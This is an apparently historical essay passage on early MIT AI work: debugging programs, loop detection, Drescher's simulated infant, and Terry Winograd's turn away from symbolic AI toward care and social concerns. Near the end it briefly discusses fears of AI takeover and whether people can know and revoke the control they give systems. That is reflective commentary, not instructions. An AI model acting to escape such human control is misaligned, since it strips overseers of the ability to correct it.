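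The debugger compares the drawing with the model and finds that the bottom of the second roof isn't horizontal, as the model requires. The well program's code for making the roof horizontal works only if the turtle starts facing north, which it did for the first well but not the second. Because the broken rule concerns direction, the debugger uses its information about making lines horizontal to calculate the missing turn, and inserts LEFT 90 before the second well.

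Their other example, which resembles HACKER's tower, is a face that must have two round eyes inside a round head. If the planner designs each part separately and gives all the circles the same default size, the eyes cannot fit inside the head. DAPR would find a warning, recorded during planning, that the parts had not been checked for independence. It would then look more closely at what "inside" requires and have the planner set different sizes.

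### Detecting endless loops

In 1973, Minsky and Papert wrote that Goldstein also planned for his program to detect loops that never end. Their first example was a beginner's LOGO procedure called COUNTDOWN, which prints a number and then calls itself with a number one smaller. It has no stopping rule, so it continues past zero into the negative numbers. This bug is easy to detect, because any procedure that always calls itself will run forever.

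The beginner then adds a line that stops the procedure when the number is 0. The procedure now works, until the beginner changes it to count down by twos. Starting from 7, it prints 7, 5, 3, 1 and then −1, skipping 0, so it never stops.

A program could detect this with algebra. If the starting number is K, the procedure stops only if K − 2X = 0 for some whole number X, and no such X exists when K is odd. This would work, but Minsky and Papert found it unnatural. A person would more likely notice that subtracting two never turns an odd number into an even one, and zero is even. They wanted the program to treat this sort of conservation as a basic concept.

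Alan Turing's halting theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Any such detector will therefore fail on some programs. Minsky and Papert argued that it could still be very useful, because people's accidental loops mostly have very simple causes. They were right, although how useful it would be depends on how often beginners make mistakes that it can recognise.

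### Two kinds of debugging

Miller (1975), in *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, called MYCROFT's method "model driven" and HACKER's "process driven". MYCROFT started from differences between the result and a description of what the programmer wanted, while HACKER started from the state of the computation when the error occurred, including which goals were active and why. Miller thought that a powerful debugger would need both, and other guidance, such as a record of recent changes to the program.

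Some computer scientists at the time hoped to make debugging largely unnecessary. Goldstein and Miller quoted a 1973 claim by Harlan Mills, a leading advocate of structured programming, that ordinary programmers could consistently write error-free program segments with ordinary care. Goldstein and Miller agreed that discipline would prevent careless errors, but argued that some bugs are "rational" because they come from sensible shortcuts that a planner takes when it lacks better information. Checking every possible interaction in advance could take more work than fixing the few that cause trouble.

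Miller had given an example from ordinary programming. One routine uses a variable that belongs to the program that calls it. Years later, somebody inserts a third routine between the two and happens to give a temporary variable the same name, which breaks the original routine. A programmer could check for every such clash, but there are many rare mistakes of this kind, and it is often less work to wait for an error to appear. Miller acknowledged that this trade-off would be different for air-traffic control or a hospital monitor.

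### What Sussman and Goldstein owed to Papert

Goldstein's debt to Papert is the clearest of the students covered so far. MYCROFT worked on turtle programs written in Papert's language, and Goldstein treated beginners' mistakes as something to understand and fix. Goldstein and Miller wrote that their ideas had developed from the work of Papert and Sussman and from Goldstein's own thesis, and the laboratory issued their report in both its LOGO and AI series. They suggested that people probably acquire skill by finding out where their usual shortcuts fail, which is close to what Papert said about children and bugs. In their 1977 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert argued that intelligence depends more on how a mind represents and uses large amounts of knowledge than on a few powerful techniques.

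But MYCROFT also drew on other work in the laboratory. Minsky and Papert compared it to SHRDLU because both programs relied on thorough knowledge of a mini-world. They also expected MYCROFT's picture descriptions to use ideas from computer vision research.

Papert's influence on Sussman is less clear. Sussman's progress report was subtitled *Teaching of Procedures*, and he wrote that the idea of an artificial programmer was related to many ideas about learning and teaching, but he declined to discuss them there. He credited the idea of a "bag of tricks" to Richard Greenblatt, one of the laboratory's best-known programmers, and most of his other ideas to watching himself program. Papert had been promoting debugging as a way to learn since 1968, so he probably influenced Sussman's choice of subject. The techniques, though, seem to have come mainly from the laboratory's programmers, including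 Sussman.

### Drescher's simulated infant

Sussman gave HACKER its facts about blocks, so it never had to discover that blocks exist. Piaget had argued that infants have to learn that there are objects at all. A young baby who watches someone hide a toy under a cloth usually does not search for it, and Piaget concluded that the baby does not yet think of the toy as still existing. In his 1989 thesis, which became the book *Made-Up Minds* (1991), Drescher turned this account into a learning program.

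The program controlled the hand and gaze of a simulated infant. It began with basic actions and simple sensations, such as touch at the hand or a shape in one part of the visual field. It had no built-in knowledge that something it saw and something it touched might be the same object.

The program stored what it learned in units called schemas, each with a context, an action and a result. One schema might record that if the hand is beside the mouth (context), moving the hand sideways (action) leads to a touch on the mouth (result). Each schema was a prediction, and the program could chain several to reach a goal, using the result of one as the context of the next.

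The hard part is finding useful schemas among a huge number of possible ones. Moving the hand sideways rarely leads to a touch on the mouth, so the connection looks like chance until you know the right context. But you can't look for the context until you suspect a connection. Drescher's program solved this in two stages. It first looked for results that were more common after an action than without it, even if still rare. It then looked for conditions that made such a result more reliable, and created a new schema that included them.

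The program needed another step to represent lasting objects. Suppose the infant reaches to a certain place and sometimes touches something there. This schema is unreliable, and what the infant currently sees or feels may not explain why. But if reaching there has just worked, it will probably work again soon. When the program found this pattern, it created a new item to represent the unknown condition that made the schema work. Here the condition is that an object is at that place. The item could stay on after the infant looked away or withdrew its hand, so the program could represent something it no longer perceived. Other schemas could then help the program determine when the item should be on, for example if the infant saw something at the same place.

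Drescher ran the program on a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working in parallel. The program learned how shifts of gaze move images across the visual field, how sight and touch correspond, and that something can remain at a given place while unperceived. These are among the earliest steps in Piaget's account. Drescher could only describe how the same mechanism might achieve the later ones.

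The program gives some support to Piaget's claim that a child can construct the idea of an object rather than being born with it. It shows that a general learning method can build part of that idea in a very simple world, but not that babies build it the same way. The subject suggests Papert's influence, though Drescher could also have taken Piaget's ideas directly from Piaget's books. The program's methods draw less on Papert's work on debugging. HACKER rewrote a procedure after a single failure, whereas Drescher's program gathered statistics over many trials before it added a schema.

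## How Winograd came to reject his early approach, 1973–2026

When Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973, he still hoped to improve on SHRDLU by finding better ways to represent knowledge. By 1986, when he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he no longer thought any formal representation would be enough.

### Frames and KRL

Winograd left MIT for practical reasons, not over a disagreement about AI. According to strategy+business's *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), his wife Carol had just found a hospital job in San Francisco, and Stanford needed someone to fill in for a natural language professor for a year. The professor never returned, and Winograd stayed for forty years.

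At MIT, Winograd had argued for storing knowledge as procedures. In his lectures of March 1974, he compared this with the alternatives and sketched a representation that would combine their advantages. He developed the idea in *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy* (1975). A frame, as Minsky had proposed the year before, collects what one normally expects of some kind of thing. A frame for a birthday party has places for the guests, the presents and the cake. A program fills these in from the text it reads and assumes the usual details where the text gives none. The frame can hold both facts and procedures for working out missing details. With both, SHRDLU might have been able to say whether a pyramid can support a pyramid.

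Winograd then designed KRL, short for Knowledge Representation Language, with Daniel Bobrow of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. A program in KRL could describe one thing from several viewpoints, such as a person as a traveller, a customer and a parent. It reasoned largely by comparing a new object or event with a stored description of a typical one. The design drew on psychologists' findings about how people represent knowledge and solve problems.

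According to strategy+business, KRL went badly partly because the computers of the time were too slow for it. Another problem was probably that somebody still had to decide beforehand which viewpoints mattered and what a typical traveller was like, and a richer language required more of these decisions.

### Dreyfus, Flores and Searle

Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the mid-1960s that human skill does not consist of following rules, so AI researchers could not reproduce it by writing rules down. In a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert mainly argued that Dreyfus had misunderstood the programs he wrote about and had drawn sweeping conclusions from his mistakes.

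Dreyfus later argued that a mini-world is not a small piece of the real world. The world of business, for instance, makes sense only to somebody who already knows what people want and what they owe one another, so researchers cannot describe it separately and attach it to other worlds afterwards. This would explain why the MIT laboratory had failed to join its mini-worlds, but it might also have failed because joining them was very difficult, though possible.

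Winograd met Flores in 1976. Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and had spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup, reading philosophy that friends and family smuggled in. The Chilean government would release him only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors created one in the computer science department. Winograd was in the same department but had never heard of Flores until a Chilean scientist asked him how Flores was. In his interview with Vendelø, Winograd recalled that Flores handed him a book on the philosophy of science and told him to read it. They decided to write a paper together, which grew into a monograph and then the 1986 book.

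The two also went to informal lunches in Berkeley that Dreyfus led with John Searle, another philosopher and critic of AI. Nobody there set out to convert anyone, according to strategy+business, but Winograd came away thinking of cognition as fundamentally biological. In a 2000 foreword quoted by Vendelø, Winograd described his talks with Dreyfus as an influence on his "complete shift of research direction".

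Winograd told Vendelø that he spent about five years out of AI with no label for his work, which was "a sort of philosophical writing", but he did not give a year for the shift. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (1980) already treated language largely as something people do with one another, and not only as a way to pass on descriptions of the world. So the change seems to have begun around 1976, and he had made it public by 1980.

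### The argument of the 1986 book

Winograd and Flores concluded that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior". They drew on Martin Heidegger's philosophy, Humberto Maturana's biology and Searle's theory of language.

Winograd and Flores took from Heidegger the idea that people mostly act without consulting a description of what they are doing. Somebody hammering a nail doesn't think about the hammer until it slips or breaks. People rely on a similar unspoken background when they talk. In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but doesn't help someone who wants a drink. A rule that "water" means drinking water would fail when somebody was looking for the cause of a damp shelf. They concluded that nobody can write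 the whole background down, because each attempt relies on more of it.

A program may not need the whole background, however. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, aimed to write down enough common sense by hand to be useful. Winograd and Flores accepted that programs could do well in what they called systematic domains, where people have already reduced the subject to a fixed set of terms and questions, but they denied that ordinary conversation was like this. That is a fair answer to Cyc. However, their premise does not show that a machine could never learn the background as children do, without anyone stating it.

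A programmer has to choose in advance which objects, properties and relations a program will deal with. The program may combine these in ways the programmer did not foresee, but it cannot take account of anything outside them. Winograd and Flores called this blindness. SHRDLU's inability to represent an arch is a clear example, although not one they used.

Winograd and Flores acknowledged that people have blind spots too. But they argued that when a person's usual way of looking at things stops working, the person can find another, whereas a program depends on its programmer to supply one. They thought learning programs had the same limitation, because a program that adjusts its own numerical settings still searches only among the possibilities its programmer laid out. This argument is convincing for the learning programs they had in mind, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which adjusted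 the weights given to board features that Samuel had mostly chosen himself. It is much less convincing for a system that forms its own features.

The third premise came from Searle, who had developed J. L. Austin's idea that to say something is often to do something, such as to promise, request or order. Someone who makes a promise takes on a commitment that others can hold them to. Winograd and Flores applied this to plain statements as well, since anyone who says there is water in the refrigerator should be ready to back it up. They held that a computer can print the words of a promise but cannot take on the commitment, so it cannot really take part in a conversation.

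A bank's computer can approve a loan, though, and the bank then has to pay. Winograd and Flores would say that the bank makes the commitment and the computer only conveys it, as a letter would. They seem right about who is responsible. But it is less clear that responsibility has much to do with understanding, since a six-year-old cannot sign a contract but understands most everyday conversation.

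They therefore concluded that designers should treat computers as tools for people who act and talk together. Flores's company Action Technologies released such a tool, the Coordinator, in 1986. Office workers used it to label an email as, for example, a "request" or an "offer", and a meeting as a "conversation for action" or a "conversation for possibilities". The program then kept track of what people had agreed to do.

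The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected, in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994), that such labels can serve to discipline and control the people who have to use them. Evgeny Morozov, in his Boston Review essay *The AI We Deserve* (2024), also faulted the Coordinator for treating cooperation as a matter of reaching defined goals. In his reply, *Machines of Caring Grace* (2024), Winograd admitted that the company had marketed the Coordinator as a way to make organisations more efficient, but said that its purpose was to help people be explicit about their commitments. This does not quite answer Suchman's objection, because the Coordinator's designers had fixed the possible kinds of message in advance, which is what Winograd and Flores had criticised in AI programs.

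The book made Winograd unpopular with some of his colleagues. Reid Hoffman, then a student of his and later a founder of LinkedIn, told strategy+business that John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, called Winograd "totally crazy". Winograd also could not easily give philosophy to computer science graduate students as a subject. He told Vendelø that the book ended with "a kind of open promissory note", a claim that its theory should guide the design of real systems. He tried to apply the theory in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and helped set up Stanford's programme in the subject in 1991. He had come to see that computers could be made easier to use without making them speak English. Designers could use research on how people think to make computers suit their users, rather than to make computers imitate human thought.

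### Minsky's values and the politics of computing

Winograd told Vendelø that he differed from Minsky in two major ways. First, Minsky believed that minds are much the same in nature as AI programs, an assumption that Winograd and Flores had attacked. Second, in Winograd's view, Minsky had something like a religion, in which higher intelligence was good in itself. Winograd described himself as more political and social, and said that other human values came first for him.

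He acted on those values in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which he helped to found. Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* records that he sat on its national board from 1984 to 1996 and was its president from 1987 to 1990. CPSR grew out of fear of nuclear war. It mainly opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Winograd thought the plan relied on false assumptions about what computing could do.

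When Vendelø asked whether this was connected with his departure from AI, Winograd said that the two were "really separate". CPSR dealt with AI only where military funding or weapons depended on it, and took no position on whether the theory of AI was right. Still, Winograd was already linking AI with institutions that disregard people. In a 1987 talk that Morozov quoted, he compared the effect of AI techniques on the mind to bureaucracy's effect on social life.

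### The 1986 argument and language models

In 2000 Winograd took a much less absolute position than the book had. He told Vendelø that thinking is "purely a mechanical process" and that he knew of no ultimate limit to artificial intelligence. But he rejected the idea that thinking about a dog means activating some computer-like symbol for a dog. He expected the missing science to come from biology rather than from further work on computers, perhaps after another 10, 20 or 50 years of research.

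When Winograd was a student, researchers argued heatedly over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90% accurate without such understanding, using only statistics and a lot of processing. Winograd expected the same methods to spread to other tasks, such as visual recognition, over the next twenty years, but he did not think anyone would say of the results, "This machine is thinking like a person." He was right that the methods would spread, but he badly underestimated how capable they would become.

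Language models are a direct test of the book's first two premises. They learn by predicting text and form their own internal features as they do, without a programmer giving them a list of the objects and relations in the world. One of Winograd's own examples, from 1972, shows the difference. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if you change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. You can't work this out from the grammar without knowing something about councils and protests. Hector Levesque and colleagues later built a test from such pairs of sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and by 2019 language models were getting about 90% of them right.

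So the background did not have to be written down. Winograd and Flores were right that hand-written rules would not capture it, and the success of a quite different method supports them. But they also said that machines could not exhibit intelligent behaviour, and this has turned out to be false. In 2024 Morozov, who cannot program, described how ChatGPT wrote the code for a language-learning app in less than an afternoon. The app gave him sixty personalised stories in six languages, with audio, in fifteen minutes. Models have become far more capable since then.

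In his reply to Morozov, Winograd acknowledged that blindness persists but now has a different source. He agreed with the anthropologist Arturo Escobar that technology tends to favour a single view of the world, one that puts efficiency and growth first. He attributed this tendency in AI to how companies collect data, train networks and deploy models, and explicitly not to "closed world" assumptions, meaning a program's fixed list of what exists.

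The claim about commitment is different, because no amount of fluent conversation could refute it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from a chatbot on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for its own words. Winograd and Flores would have expected this, but the ruling shows only where the law places responsibility at present. It doesn't show that a machine could never bear any, or that the chatbot failed to understand the question.

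### Care

Since 2024 Winograd has said less about understanding and more about care. In *Machines of Caring Grace* he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that "computers don't give a damn", and called this just as true of language models as of the programs Haugeland had in mind. Winograd sees care as a foundation of human meaning rather than a kind of intelligence, so he thinks a more intelligent machine would be no closer to having it. In *What’s up with AI*, his slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, he listed ten supposed differences between people and computers, including consciousness, understanding and belief (Winograd, 2025). He then set "Care" apart from them all and connected it with the uncertainty of living.

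This position is safer than the one he held in 1986 because it includes no prediction about what machines will be unable to do, but that also makes it hard to test. It is mainly useful as advice about where to use machines. Winograd told The Almanac, a Californian local newspaper, that AI is "tremendously useful", but that people should not hand over to it anything that gives them a feeling of meaning or value. One example in his 2025 slides was a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. A four-year-old told it that she loved it, as she told all her toys, and this one replied that it loved her too.

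The advice is harder to apply where the human alternative does not care either. Winograd's own example of an uncaring system is the official who understands your concern but says that the rules are the rules. A person facing that official might reasonably prefer a patient machine. Winograd would probably answer that we should change the office, since he wants computers to improve dealings between people, not replace them.

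Winograd has become more worried about AI's effect on jobs. In 2017 strategy+business reported that he dismissed the fear that robots will take our jobs as simple Luddism. By 2025 he listed income disparity first among his concerns about AI, and he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the prospect of massive unemployment. He told The Almanac that automation could bring general prosperity or destabilising unemployment, depending on politics and economics. He thought major social unrest was very likely within a couple of decades.

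He has been more consistent about the idea that AI might take over. In 2017 he said the real worry was people choosing to give control to systems without human judgment, such as the algorithms that decide who gets a loan. He told The Almanac much the same thing, saying that what machines take over "depends on what you let them take over" and that they have no armies. This assumes that people will know what they have let a system do and that they can take it back, and those who worry about losing control of AI doubt both assumptions.

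Winograd is also sceptical of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In his 2025 slides he called it naïve to assume that there are general human values that anyone could spell out, and he preferred to add guardrails against particular kinds of response. He gave a talk with the same title at Stanford in February 2026, according to a seminar notice that Herb Jellinek circulated (2026). His objection closely resembles the first premise of the 1986 book, with values in place of background knowledge, and it has a similar weakness. Developers do write down principles for their models, but they also train them on people's judgments of particular answers, which doesn't require a complete list of values. It is still hard to know whether models learn the right thing from those judgments.
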